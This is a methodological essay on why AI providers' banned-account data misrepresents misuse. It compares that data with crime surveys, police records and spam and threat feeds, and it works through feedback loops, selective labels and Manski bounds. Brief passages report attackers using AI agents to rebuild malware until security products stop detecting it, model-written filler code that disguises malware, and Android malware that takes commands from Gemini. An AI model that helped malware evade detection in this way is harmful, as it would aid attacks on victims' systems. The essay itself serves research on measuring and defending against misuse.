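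De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for biased samples often can't solve the problem, even when the records contain everything that influenced the decisions. If a provider has never investigated a certain kind of account, it has no examples of that kind to give more weight. De-Arteaga and her colleagues propose filling some of the gaps with cases on which experts consistently agree. A provider could, for example, label an account harmless if every investigator would dismiss it. This would save time, but any mistake that all the investigators share would enter the data.

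### Offenders who change their behaviour

The urn model assumes that crime rates stay the same wherever the officer goes, but offenders respond to enforcement. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* cites legal scholar Bernard Harcourt's argument that predictive policing can suppress crime where police concentrate and increase it where surveillance is lighter. In the Los Angeles trial, an average amount of patrolling based on the algorithm's maps was associated with a 7.4% drop in crime, compared with 3.5% for the analysts' maps, but the data were too noisy to establish that the algorithm did better.

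Deterrence can offset a feedback loop. In the invented example, suppose that phishers start to leave when phishing gets more than 60 reviews, and that the phishing rate has fallen from 12% to 10% by the time it gets 75. The phishing and malware rates are now equal, so the split of reviews stops drifting at 75 to 25. An analyst who saw this stable split might conclude that phishing was three times as common as malware, although the two would now be equally common.

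Offenders who stay and learn to avoid detection can make the feedback loop harder to see. Reviewers would find less phishing per review, just as if the phishers had left, and the provider might move its reviews elsewhere while phishing continued. Guru and colleagues found that phishing fell by 8.6% between the two halves of their study, which could be because phishers left, because they learned to avoid detection, or because Anthropic's attention shifted. Evidence from outside the provider's accounts, such as the number of phishing emails that reach its users' targets, could help to distinguish these explanations.

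### Finding a loop and weakening it

A provider can check for a feedback loop by comparing each category's share of finds with the effort spent on it. In the example with equal rates, phishing made up 60% of the finds, but reviews in both categories found misuse 10% of the time, so phishing had more finds only because it got more reviews. Publishing the number of reviews beside the number of bans would let readers make the same comparison.

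The share of reviews that find misuse can be misleading if staff check the most suspicious accounts first. That share will fall as they work down the list, so a category with many reviews can look less affected by misuse than it is. Comparing accounts with similar classifier scores would reduce this problem.

Outside tips provide another check because they don't depend directly on the provider's classifiers. Suppose tips lead to 50 confirmed fraud accounts, and the classifier had flagged only 20 of them beforehand. Its recall for fraud that outsiders notice would then be about 40%, whatever its score on past bans. If the mix of misuse found by classifiers increasingly differs from the mix in tips, a feedback loop is one possible cause, but the sources of the tips may also have changed.

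A small experiment can test for feedback more directly. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) proposes adding a little random noise to a system's scores and checking whether later scores move with it. Today's and tomorrow's scores are usually similar even without feedback, so their similarity isn't evidence of it. But random noise is unrelated to anything else about an account, so it can affect tomorrow's score only through feedback. If raising a score by 10 points at random makes the next one 3 points higher on average, the strength of the feedback, β, is 0.3. Wager and colleagues tried the method on part of a search engine.

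In its simplest form, the uncertainty of the estimate is

standard error of β = spread of later scores ÷ (spread of the noise × √number of accounts)

where both spreads are standard deviations. With 10,000 accounts, later scores that vary by 15 points and noise of 2 points, the standard error is 0.075. Noise of 5 points would reduce it to 0.03. More noise gives a clearer answer but makes the scores less useful, as *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) points out. A provider could limit the damage by adding noise only to the scores that decide the order of reviews, and leaving the decision to ban unchanged.

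This design can miss feedback when the provider uses bans to retrain its classifiers. A banned account gets no later score, and the ban may mainly affect the scores of similar accounts. To detect that effect, the provider could randomly raise or lower the review priority of whole groups of accounts, such as those that use a particular technique, and check whether the retrained classifier scores new members of those groups differently.

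Differences between reviewers can help too. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) presents a way to evaluate predictions that uses the fact that some decision-makers are more lenient than others. If a provider assigned flagged accounts to investigators at random, the findings of those who most readily opened full investigations would show what their colleagues missed by dismissing similar cases. This method covers only flagged accounts, so it can't replace random reviews of unflagged ones.

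The easiest remedy is better record-keeping. For each ban, a provider can record which channel first identified the account, which version of a classifier flagged it, and how likely the account was to be reviewed at the time. Engineers can then weight the detected accounts before retraining a classifier, and analysts can separate accounts found through tips from those the provider found itself. These records take little effort to keep but are hard to reconstruct later, because the chance of review depends on how busy the staff were and what else was in the queue.

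## Checking against outside sources: lessons from crime statistics

Better records can show how a provider found the accounts it banned, but they don't cover the accounts it never noticed. To learn about those, the provider needs a source that doesn't depend on its own detection. Police records have the same limitation, which criminologists have been working on since the 1960s.

### Asking victims instead of the police

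Biderman and Reiss (1967), in *On Exploring the "Dark Figure" of Crime*, describe the dark figure as events that count as crimes by some criterion but do not appear in the statistics. Its size therefore depends on whose statistics one uses. A stabbing missing from police files may appear in a hospital's, and OpenAI may have caught an account that Anthropic missed.

One way to measure the dark figure is to ask the public. *Surveys of Population Samples for Estimating Crime Incidence* (Biderman, 1967) describes early surveys for a US presidential commission, one national and three in individual cities. Interviewers asked random samples of people whether they had been victims of crime. The main difficulties were that few people had been victims and most incidents were not very memorable.

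The permanent US survey began in 1973. As Biderman and Dodge describe it, interviewers spoke to nearly 132,000 people twice a year for three years, each time about the previous six months. The survey in England and Wales began in 1982. According to the Office for National Statistics' *User guide to crime statistics for England and Wales* (2026), interviewers visit addresses from a postal file, pick one person aged 16 or over at random in each household, and accept no substitutes.

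Crime victim surveys are a useful check on police statistics because a person's chance of selection does not depend on whether the police know about the crime. Interviewers also ask victims whether the police found out, so the survey can estimate both the amount of crime and the share the police learn about.

### How much crime reaches the police

Police in England and Wales heard about only 36% of the incidents, excluding fraud and computer misuse, in the survey for the year to March 2026 (ONS, *Crime in England and Wales*, 2026). US police heard about 48% of violent crime and 30% of property crime in 2024. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) gives these US figures and breaks them down by type of crime.

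| Type of crime (US) | Reported to police, 2023 | Reported to police, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 42.4% | 73.4% |
| Aggravated assault | 57.1% | 69.1% |
| Simple assault | 40.9% | 40.4% |
| Rape or sexual assault | 46.0% | 23.6% |
| Motor vehicle theft | 72.4% | 75.0% |
| Burglary or trespassing | 42.7% | 40.7% |
| Other theft | 24.8% | 25.4% |

The large changes for robbery and sexual assault are statistically significant, but a single year is weak evidence of a trend because both crimes are rare and the 2024 figures come from about half the usual sample. The other half answered a new version of the survey.

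Reporting rates differ enough between crime types to distort the mix of crimes in police data. Motor vehicle theft made up 6% of property crimes in the 2024 survey but 16% of those reported to the police, because victims were about 2.7 times as likely to report it as other property crimes. The odds rule applies here too, with a measured ratio instead of an invented one.

### Recorded crime rose while the survey fell

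Police in England and Wales recorded 44% more crimes in the year to March 2026 than in the year to March 2015 (5.2 million, up from 3.6 million), again leaving out fraud and computer misuse. The survey's estimates show declines that the police figures alone would not reveal. In the ten years to March 2026, its estimate of violence fell by 33%, from 1.5 million incidents to 989,000, and its estimates of theft and criminal damage fell by 29% and 47%.

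ONS attributes most of the growth in recorded crime to better recording. Police were supposed to record any allegation that would amount to a crime unless they had credible evidence against it, but they did not always do so. In January 2014, the statistics regulator found that the police data might not be reliable or consistent. From April 2015, a new rule also required police to record crimes reported by parents, carers and professionals even when the victim had not confirmed them. Recorded violence then rose sharply during a decade in which the survey showed violence falling.

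The regulator responded in 2014 by removing the police figures' accreditation, the label for official statistics that meet its standards. It later restored the label for homicide figures, which come from a separate index, but not for the rest. Inspectors now check how well each force records crime. ONS still publishes the police figures, but says which source to use for which crime. It prefers the survey for trends in violence, theft and fraud. For homicide, robbery and offences involving weapons, it prefers police data, because a survey either can't cover these crimes or finds too few cases to measure them well.

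ONS also explains particular jumps. In April 2025, the Home Office made clear to police forces that a shoplifter who uses or threatens violence against a shop worker has committed robbery. Recorded robberies of businesses rose by 91% over the following year, and total robberies by 10%, although robberies of personal property fell by 9%. A reader who knows what changed and when can discount the rise. Anthropic gives no such explanation with its ban totals.

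Hospital admissions provide a third source on knife crime. Police recorded 8% fewer knife offences in the year to March 2026, and provisional hospital data showed 5% fewer admissions for assault with a sharp object. The two counts differ in scope, since many knife offences injure nobody. But hospitals don't follow police recording rules, so a change in those rules could not have produced both falls. The hospital figures are therefore good evidence that the fall in knife crime is real.

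### Surveys make mistakes too

The new version of the US survey shows how much the result can depend on the questions. In 2024, statisticians randomly assigned half the sample to the old version and half to the new one. The old version gave 23.3 violent victimizations per 1,000 people and the new one gave 28.7, according to Truman and Tapp (2026) in *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*. For property crime, the old version gave 97.6 per 1,000 households and the new one gave 138.0. The new total includes vandalism, but without it the rate would still be about 128, 31% higher than the old one.

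Asher (2026), in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out*, points out that the gap between the old and new versions of the survey was generally larger for crimes that people often don't report. For example, the rate of sexual assault was 2.0 per 1,000 in the old version and 3.2 in the new one, while the robbery rate was 2.2 in both. Car theft is an exception, because its rate was 6.3 in the old version and 8.9 in the new one although victims usually report it. If the extra incidents are real, the old survey also had a dark figure of crimes it didn't count.

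Running the old and new versions of the survey in the same year prevented a serious mistake. The new survey shows a 19% fall in property crime, to a preliminary rate of 111.2 for 2025. Comparing that rate with the old survey's 97.6 for 2024 would have suggested a 14% rise. Running an old and a new classifier on the same activity guards against the same kind of mistake.

People can also refuse to take part. The response rate in England and Wales fell from 64% before the pandemic to 42% in the year to March 2023, and has recovered only to about 48%. The regulator suspended the survey's accreditation in July 2022 because of such concerns and restored it in October 2024. ONS adjusts the results to match the population's known characteristics, but this can't correct for every difference between victims who refuse and those who answer.

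Surveys of cybercrime losses have a more severe problem, which Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research describe in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011). If 1,000 people represent a population of 200 million, each answer stands for 200,000 people, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national estimate. One exaggerated answer can add billions, and nobody can report a negative loss to offset it. Florêncio and Herley found evidence that a few very large answers dominated most such surveys, and that sometimes only one or two people supplied most of the total.

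Even when everyone answers honestly, an estimate of losses depends heavily on whether the sample happens to include one of the rare large ones. Counting victims instead of dollars is safer because each person can add only one to the count, but false reports can still distort the count when the crime is rare. Suppose a survey of 1,000 people includes five real victims. If 1% of the others wrongly said yes, there would be about 15 apparent victims, three times the true number.

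Crime statisticians can partly limit the effect of extreme answers on their estimates. When a victim described a series of similar crimes, ONS used to count no more than five. This kept the estimates steady from year to year, but it understated violence and may have hidden much of the abuse suffered by women with violent partners. Since December 2018, ONS has used a higher limit for crimes that are often repeated, based on the 98th percentile of the number of incidents victims report. It also publishes figures with no limit, so readers can see how much difference the limit makes. An analyst whose data includes a reseller with 20,000 accounts could similarly publish results with and without that reseller.

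### The nearest thing to a victim survey for AI misuse

An interviewer could ask people whether a criminal had used AI against them, but most victims would have to guess. A burglary victim knows that someone broke in, whereas someone who receives a fluent phishing email usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it.

Those guesses could create a false trend. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a survey finds 1,000 fraud victims every year, and that AI helped the fraudster in 200 of the cases.

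| | Blame AI correctly | Blame AI wrongly | Apparent share involving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 80 of 200 | 200 of 800 | 28% |
| Second year, after more news about AI fraud | 120 of 200 | 280 of 800 | 40% |

The true share is 20% in both years, but the survey would overestimate it both times and show a sharp rise because people had become more suspicious.

Experts are better at recognising AI use, but they need traces of it. In its May 2026 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group describes CANFAIL, malware used against Ukrainian organisations, whose code contains comments identifying blocks that do nothing. Analysts concluded that a model had probably written this filler to disguise the program's purpose. PROMPTSPY, which gives attackers hidden access to Android phones, was easier to connect to AI because it sends a description of the phone's screen to Gemini and follows the reply.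 Its code contains the instructions for Gemini and the address for reaching it.

Investigators who work from the victim's side are most likely to notice AI when the malware calls a model, or when the attacker leaves model-written comments in the code. They will probably miss an attacker's use of a model to translate a message or research a target, because only the provider could see it.

Each of the available outside sources covers part of the problem. Breach investigations are the best evidence of what attackers did inside a network, and Verizon's records showed no sign that AI had increased phishing's share of break-ins. But these investigations cover only break-ins that someone noticed and investigated. They leave out small companies that never discover a theft and people who lose their savings to romance scams.

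Fraud reports cover more individuals, but many victims never report the fraud. In England and Wales, recorded fraud also includes reports from two industry bodies, Cifas and UK Finance, whose membership changes over time. A new national service, Report Fraud, started in December 2025, and ONS has temporarily stopped publishing recorded fraud and cybercrime while the police bring the old data into line with the new. Reports from Cifas used to count only as information, but now count as crimes if they meet the official rules. When publication resumes, the total could jump even if fraud hasn't increased, and people could easily attribute the jump to AI by mistake.

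The survey avoids that problem and estimates 4.5 million fraud incidents in the year to March 2026, up 32% since the year to March 2017. About 2.8 million involved bank and credit accounts. Providers' case studies give more attention to romance and investment scams, in which criminals exchange messages for weeks and a chatbot is especially useful. The difference suggests provider data is a poor guide to the overall mix of fraud, although it may be a better guide to the part that involves AI.

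Offender forums show what criminals advertise and recommend to each other. Lin and colleagues found few listings about uncensored models, but people who can run such a model themselves don't need to buy or sell anything. Sellers also have good reason to exaggerate what their tools can do.

Incident databases, such as the OECD's, collect cases from the news. They are useful for finding examples, but one entry can describe anything from a single scam to hundreds of accounts. The number of entries also depends on what journalists find interesting, so it can rise when AI becomes a bigger story.

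A more promising check is to measure total harm, whether or not AI was involved. The England and Wales survey estimated 798,000 incidents of computer misuse, including hacking and viruses, in its latest year. The change from the year before was not statistically significant, and the estimate was about 55% below that for the year to March 2017. In a separate government survey, 19% of businesses had been victims of cybercrime, similar to the previous year.

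These results are hard to reconcile with a surge in successful attacks on British households and businesses during the period Anthropic studied. They do not show that AI made no difference, because attackers may have used it to do the same work more cheaply, or better defences may have cancelled out its effect. The household survey covers crimes only up to February 2026, so it can't be used to check the rise in AI-driven attacks that the NCSC reported from September.

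### When two sources are really one

Police records and victim surveys are useful together because a mistake in one does not automatically appear in the other. Lauritsen and Lopez (2025), in *When Crime Statistics Diverge*, stress the importance of considering both when assessing changes in US crime. Such a comparison is much less useful if one source took its data from the other.

For example, Guru and colleagues supplied the findings on how attackers use AI in Verizon's 2026 data breach report, and those findings cover 11 of the same 12 months as the 832-account study. A reader might mistake them for independent confirmation of the study because the report comes from a different company. If all of Verizon's 793 actors are among the 832, they make up 95% of that study's sample. Only Verizon's own breach records can serve as an independent check.

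The overlap with the OECD's monitor is easier to miss. The monitor lists Anthropic's study as an incident, alongside actual attacks. Someone might count the monitor's monthly entries to test whether AI-enabled attacks were rising, and would then be counting Anthropic's announcement of a rise as separate evidence for it. The OECD labels its reasons for this classification as AI-generated. Readers would need to trace the entry to its original source to discover the overlap.

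Sources can also depend on each other without sharing a dataset. Anthropic regularly passes technical indicators, such as signs that identify an attacker's tools, to partners in government and industry. If a partner uses them to find an attack, that case isn't independent evidence of how well Anthropic's data represents attackers. Anthropic's risk score also draws partly on public threat intelligence, so a group may score higher because security firms have already written about it. A match between high scores and well-known groups would then partly result from how the score is calculated.

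The value of an outside case as a check on a provider's data depends on how the case was first discovered. A break-in that a victim discovered through its own security systems is a better test than one that began with the provider's tip. If Anthropic had already banned the attacker's account, that would be some evidence of good recall. If Anthropic had no record of the attacker, it might have missed the account, or the attacker might never have used Claude.

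Google's reports come closer to this kind of check because they draw on Gemini accounts, Mandiant's investigations of break-ins and Google Threat Intelligence Group's own research. For example, data on banned Gemini accounts alone would have missed the exploit that criminals apparently built with another model. On the open internet, the group also found Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign that apparently used cloned voices to impersonate real journalists.

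Counting only requests can also make propaganda campaigns look more active than the public evidence suggests. Google saw people ask its models for help with propaganda articles and other material, but it had not found the resulting content anywhere in public. The content may have gone unused, or Google may have failed to recognise it.

The three sources are not fully independent either. The same organisation runs them, and its analysts could follow up a suspicious Gemini account by looking for related activity elsewhere. The report also describes selected cases without giving the number from each source, so readers can tell that gaps exist but not how large they are. Google could make its reports much more useful for this purpose by stating which source first revealed each case and whether either of the others had revealed it separately.

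## Comparing several collections: lessons from spam and threat data

Spam researchers can often make the comparison that Google's reports don't allow, because many organisations collect unwanted email independently and some share it. Researchers can then check what each collection contains that the others lack. A continually updated collection of this kind is called a feed.

### Ways to collect spam

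One method uses trap addresses, which belong to nobody, so almost any email that arrives is spam. Project Honey Pot hides such addresses in web pages and records which computer picked up each one. It had more than 35 million trap addresses by February 2009, according to *Revealing social networks of spammers through spectral clustering* (2013). Phishing made up 3.5% of the spam these traps received, but that figure covers only senders who take addresses from web pages. A phisher using a stolen customer list would probably never email one of these traps.

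The type of trap also matters. *On the relevance of spam feeds* (Musat and Petre, 2010) describes how the security company BitDefender built its own spam feed. A mail server that seemed willing to forward strangers' email received a lot of spam, but from only one or two templates. The company also signed trap addresses up for prize draws, and used the abandoned domains of closed businesses and misspelled names of email providers. Signing up for websites also brought in legitimate newsletters, which the company had to find and remove.

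Researchers can also collect spam directly from a botnet, a network of infected computers that an attacker controls. They run a captured copy of the botnet's software in a laboratory and record the spam it tries to send. *Studying Spamming Botnets Using Botlab* cites estimates that botnets sent about 85% of all spam at the time. With this method, researchers know exactly which botnet a message came from, which is hard to tell from the email that recipients get. But they learn nothing about botnets whose software they don't have.

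User reports contain the spam that got past the filters and annoyed someone enough to complain. *Clues in Tweets* (2022) collected text-message spam from complaints on Twitter, many of which included screenshots. The mix of categories differed from that in two older datasets, and the messages were harder to detect.

Filter logs are the closest equivalent to banned-account data. *An In-depth Analysis of Spam and Spammers* (2010) draws on more than 400,000 messages that a company's mail server had flagged with its own detection tests. Such a log will tend to undercount the kinds of messages the filter is bad at detecting. Grooten (2012), in *VBSpam comparative review November 2012*, found that commercial filters had significantly more trouble with phishing than with average spam, so their logs would probably underrepresent phishing.

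*Hunting for Spammers* (2015) points out that fake accounts set up to attract spammers on a social network produce data skewed towards spammers, so the data can't be used to estimate what share of all users are spammers either.

### Four ways to judge a feed

*Taster's choice* (Pitsillidis, Kanich and colleagues, 2012) compared spam feeds on purity, coverage, proportionality and timing. Each measure matters most for a different use of the data.

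| Measure | Meaning | Example of a use that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Purity | How much of the feed really is spam | Blocking email automatically |
| Coverage | How much of all spam the feed includes | Listing the scams in circulation |
| Proportionality | Whether campaigns have the same relative sizes in the feed as in all spam | Estimating which campaigns are largest |
| Timing | How soon a campaign appears in the feed | Measuring how long campaigns last |

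A feed can do well on one measure and badly on another. A feed with one example of every scam would have excellent coverage but would be useless for estimating the scams' relative sizes.

Several of the same researchers had already published figures showing how much feeds can differ. For *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion links from spam between August and October 2010. The table shows six of their feeds. A domain is a website's name, such as example.com, and thousands of links can lead to the same domain.

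| Feed | How the spam was collected | Links | Distinct domains | Links per domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Trap domains | 451.6 million | 1,315,292 | 343 |
| X | Trap domains | 198.9 million | 2,127,164 | 93 |
| B | Planted trap accounts | 73.6 million | 35,506 | 2,073 |
| Y | People identified it as spam | 10.7 million | 1,051,211 | 10 |
| Grum | Captured botnet | 11.9 million | 348 | 34,254 |
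| Rustock | Captured botnet | 141.6 million | 13,612,815 | 10 |

Feed Y had about a seventh as many links as Feed B but 30 times as many domains. One likely reason is that people report spam from many small campaigns, while a few big campaigns can send most of the spam that trap accounts receive. Even feeds that used the same method differed. Feed X had fewer than half as many links as Feed C but 62% more domains.

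The feeds also had few domains in common. The domain counts for all the feeds in the study add up to 18.4 million, while Levchenko and colleagues give a total of 17.8 million. If that total counts each domain once, at most about 3% of the domains appeared in two or more feeds. Most of the domains came from Rustock alone, but even among the domains in the other feeds, the share was at most about 14%.

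The best feed therefore depends on the question. Someone who wants to know which scams exist should include user reports, because even a few reports can cover many domains. Reports are a poor guide to spam volume, because people never see the messages a filter removes and report only some of the rest. A large set of traps should be better for measuring volume, although it will miss senders who choose their targets carefully. Data from a captured botnet is ideal for studying that botnet but unsuitable for almost any other question.

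Before counting Rustock's 13.6 million domains as websites, researchers also need to check how many are real, because a botnet can fill its messages with made-up domain names.

Tips to an AI provider resemble user reports. These tips may lead to few bans, but they are more likely than the provider's classifiers to reveal unfamiliar kinds of misuse.

How much an extra source adds also depends on whether messages or campaigns are counted. Musat and Petre examined 21,648 spam messages that had got past BitDefender's filters, drawn from its own feed and one widely used in the industry. The industry feed supplied about 30% of the messages. When they grouped similar messages into 3,254 campaigns, that feed supplied most of the messages in only about 18% of campaigns, and nearly all of the messages in about 15%. Counting campaigns is a better measure of what the extra feed adds, because a filter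 may need only a few examples to learn to recognise a campaign.

### Threat lists that barely overlap

Security companies also exchange lists of internet addresses that they associate with attacks. In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019) compared 47 such lists and eight lists of malicious files, using data from December 2017 to July 2018. They grouped the address lists by type of activity, such as sending spam or guessing passwords, so that they could compare each list with others meant to cover the same activity.

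Most entries still appeared in only one list. The share was 73% for addresses listed for scanning the internet for weaknesses, 88% for those listed for guessing passwords, and more than 97% for malware, botnets, spam and attempts to exploit software flaws.

Low overlap could mean that each list misses most attackers, or that the lists contain many mistakes. For scanning, Li and colleagues could partly distinguish these explanations because they had data from a network telescope, a block of more than 16 million mostly unused internet addresses. Few people have a legitimate reason to contact many unused addresses, so a computer that does so is probably scanning.

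The telescope recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses in three months, and the nine scanning lists combined contained less than 2% of them. The lists contained only around 10% even of the scanners that contacted more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day. But 85% of the addresses on the lists also appeared in the telescope's data, so the lists were mostly right about the addresses they included.

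Banned-account data could have the same combination of high purity and low coverage.

The lists were also unreliable for measuring trends. Li and colleagues compared 43 of them with data from 2016. The number of new addresses per day had risen for 21 lists, fallen for 15 and stayed about the same for seven. Among the scanning lists, one had grown more than 14-fold and another had shrunk by 97%, so at least one of them must have been a very poor measure of the amount of scanning on the internet.

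Some of these changes may come from a list's owner adding or losing sensors. *Revealing social networks of spammers through spectral clustering* accounts for this by dividing the number of emails by the number of trap addresses, so that growth in Project Honey Pot does not look like growth in spam.

Offenders can also move to places that a feed doesn't cover. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016) reports that spam feeds became much less useful for finding infected computers once spammers started renting less botnet capacity. In the Cybercrime Information Center's *Spam Trends*, reports of spam domains fell by 20% in the winter of 2023–24, while reports of spam at services that let customers create addresses under a shared domain rose tenfold. Someone who counted only domains would have concluded that spam was declining.

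Combining more lists improves coverage but can also add mistakes. Li and colleagues found that lists of malicious addresses included some belonging to GitHub and Dropbox, two widely used legitimate services. Kührer, Rossow and Holz examined 19 malware blacklists and found that a substantial number of entries were parked domains, which someone has registered but isn't using for a real website.

When an item appears on only one list, it can be hard to tell whether it is a mistake or a rare discovery. The largest file list in the study by Li and colleagues came from Facebook's platform for sharing threat data. About half of the files they checked from it were already in VirusTotal, a service that runs more than 70 antivirus scanners, but no scanner had flagged them. The files might be harmless, or they might be threats aimed at Facebook, such as malicious browser extensions, that antivirus companies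 had overlooked. AI providers will face the same difficulty if they compare lists of banned accounts. An actor whom only one provider has banned could be an innocent customer or an attacker the others missed.

### Test data that makes a filter look good

Spam research also shows why the good and bad examples used to train or test a classifier on banned accounts should come from the same source. Oda (2013), in *GSOC 2013 project discussion*, explains that spam is easy to find, but legitimate email from the same source is not. Researchers can combine a spam archive with messages from a public mailing list, but this sometimes makes classification too easy. For example, if every legitimate message ends with the mailing list's standard footer, a filter can score perfectly by looking for the footer and still fail on a real inbox.

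A provider might train a classifier to distinguish banned accounts from conversations with paid volunteers. If most of the banned accounts used a coding tool and most of the volunteers used a chat window, the classifier might learn to recognise the coding tool rather than misuse. Taking both groups from the same product and the same weeks would avoid the problem.

Privacy is the main reason researchers resort to mixed sources. Virus Bulletin's *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (2006) explains that it is almost impossible to get permission from everyone who wrote or received real email to publish it. The evaluation's organisers got around this by having participants submit their filters, which the owners of private email collections then ran. Outside researchers could likewise submit a classifier or a method of analysis to an AI provider, which could run it on private conversations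 and return only the totals.

The second warning is that a filter can do well on old spam and badly on what arrives today, because offenders change their methods. Li and colleagues measured how quickly threat data goes out of date by comparing each list's entries in 2018 with its own entries about two years earlier. Three malware lists still shared over 40% of their entries with the earlier period, while all the botnet lists except one shared none. A filter that had memorised a botnet list with no overlap in 2016 would have scored 100% on the old data and caught nothing on the same list in 2018.

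*On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation* presents real messages to a filter one at a time, in the order they arrived, so the filter can't learn from later messages. Virus Bulletin tests commercial filters on live feeds. When Musat and Petre compared their own product with competitors' on incoming spam, the detection rates of all the products fell together whenever a new wave arrived. A test on an archive of familiar campaigns would not have shown those drops.

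Anthropic's 832 accounts would be a useful test set for a new classifier, but the oldest dates from March 2025. A good score would show that the classifier could recognise known offenders from that year, while offenders in late 2026 may use newer tools and behave quite differently.

### Comparing the AI companies' reports

Researchers can apply the same approach, with some caution, to what AI companies publish. The table compares Anthropic's September 2026 report with Google's May 2026 report and four that OpenAI published between June and October.

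| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of misuse | Hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, distillation | Influence operations, fraud | Hacking, malware, influence operations |
| Routes to the cases | Its own detection, investigators, outside tips | Account investigations, a WhatsApp lead, public posts | Gemini accounts, investigations of break-ins, open research |
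| Products | Claude, including Claude Code and API access | ChatGPT | Gemini, plus malware and other material that may involve any company's model |
| Format | One collection of notable cases | Separate reports on one or two operations | Selected cases from several sources |

The first row does not show that people misuse Claude in more ways than ChatGPT or Gemini. OpenAI's reports differ from each other as much as they differ from Anthropic's. The June report covers only influence operations and the July report covers only a fraud network. They differ because OpenAI wrote about different things, not because ChatGPT's users switched from propaganda to fraud within a month. The absence of biological misuse from these reports is therefore very weak evidence that nobody tried it on ChatGPT.

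The teams also differ in expertise and incentives. Google's report draws on Mandiant's work, so it covers a lot of malware. Anthropic has a special reason to look for distillation, which threatens its business. If Google and Anthropic swapped investigators for a year, their reports would probably change considerably even if their users stayed the same.

Some of the differences may still come from the offenders themselves, who choose products that suit their work. The Russian espionage group GTG-20006 needed software that could run commands, and it wrote reusable instructions for Claude Code that ran much of its phishing operation. The Chinese operators in OpenAI's June report wanted short comments, comic strips and political cartoons.

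Comparisons between products of the same company are difficult too. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, and says Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce its ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may well be the reason, but attackers might also have had less access to those models, or Anthropic might have missed them. Knowing how many accounts used each model, and how many Anthropic investigated, would help to separate these explanations.

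Companies could make their figures much easier to compare by using the same categories and counting every case they investigated, including those they never wrote up. They could then compare accounts that used similar products and were detected in similar ways, such as chat accounts flagged by a classifier. Any remaining difference would be better evidence about the offenders, although the companies' classifiers might still differ.

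### When agreement means something

Agreement between companies is most informative when they reached the same finding by different routes. GTG-20006 used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and, if so, to modify and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it. Anthropic saw this from the attackers' side, in account records. Google reached a similar finding from the victims' side, in the filler code of the CANFAIL malware. The techniques differ, but both cases show attackers using AI to hide malware. Because the evidence came from different sources, a quirk of one company's detection can't explain both findings.

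This kind of agreement is good evidence that a practice isn't confined to one company's users, but not of how common it is.

Two reports can also agree because one company tipped off the other. Li and colleagues faced this problem with their threat lists. One small list of password-guessing addresses shared 93% of its entries with a much larger list, where most of the shared entries had appeared first. The entries could have been copied, but the lists' operators might also have detected many of the same attackers independently. If AI companies recorded which actors each had found independently, the overlap could help estimate how many actors all of them had missed.

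Several companies can also miss the same activity. OpenAI reports that China's strategy for "cyber special operations" emphasises Chinese open-weight models that operators run themselves. So even if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all found few Chinese operations of a certain kind, such operations could still be common. OpenAI says it can't determine why the operators in its June report used an American model instead.

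### Private conversations can't be trapped

The comparison with spam has an important limit because outside researchers have no equivalent way to collect private conversations with an AI model. Spammers have to send their messages to strangers, and they can't easily tell a trap address from a real person's. Scanners have to contact other people's computers, so a network telescope can record them. A private conversation with an AI model reaches only the provider.

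The difference matters less when users send the results of the conversation to strangers. OpenAI found probably fake accounts on X that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. None of them appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so searching ChatGPT accounts for their posts would have found nothing. OpenAI linked them to one of the Chinese operations because the accounts on X reposted and interacted with each other. Trap phone numbers and email addresses could also collect scam messages, including those from people no AI company had banned. The messages alone would rarely show whether a model had written them.

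Someone who asks a model to plan a break-in or explain how to alter a virus may not send anyone anything for months, or ever. Traps can therefore provide an outside check on fraud and propaganda, but they show very little about how often people ask for help with hacking or biological weapons and then go no further.

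## Correcting figures from data already collected

When no outside source exists, an analyst can still try to correct the figures for accounts missing from the records. Every correction requires some assumption about those accounts. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, describes a Law of Decreasing Credibility, by which stronger assumptions give more precise but less believable answers, so it makes sense to begin with the method that requires the weakest assumptions.

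### Bounds

Guru and colleagues found that 6.5% of their 832 accounts used Claude for lateral movement. Let d be the fraction of all malicious cyber accounts that the dataset contains, and m the unknown share of the missing accounts that used Claude this way. Then

share among all malicious accounts = 0.065 × d + m × (1 − d)

Since m must be between 0 and 1, the true share lies between 0.065d and 0.065d + (1 − d). Manski shows that the data alone can't justify a narrower range. The table also gives the range for malware development, which appeared in 67.3% of the accounts.

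| Fraction of malicious accounts in the data (d) | Lateral movement | Malware development |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% to 16% | 61% to 71% |
| 50% | 3% to 53% | 34% to 84% |
| 10% | 1% to 91% | 7% to 97% |

The range is 1 − d wide regardless of how many accounts the dataset has. *Confidence intervals for partially identified parameters*, by Imbens and Manski, shows how to add a margin for chance variation. With 832 accounts and d at 50%, that margin would be less than 2 percentage points at each end for either behaviour, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the missing accounts.

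Even ranges this wide show how complete the data must be to prove a claim. To prove that most malicious accounts develop malware, the dataset would have to contain more than 74% of them (0.5 ÷ 0.673). The rise from 33.5% to 56.1% in the share of actors at medium risk or higher is even harder to prove. The dataset would have to contain more than 82% of malicious accounts in each half of the year, assuming the fraction was the same in both. Otherwise, the true share in the first half could have equaled or exceeded the share in the second.

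Nobody knows d for all malicious accounts on Claude. But Anthropic should be able to count the accounts it banned for cyber misuse, including those it knew too little about to code. If it had banned 1,040, the 832 coded accounts would be 80% of them, and readers could calculate bounds for that group without guessing d.

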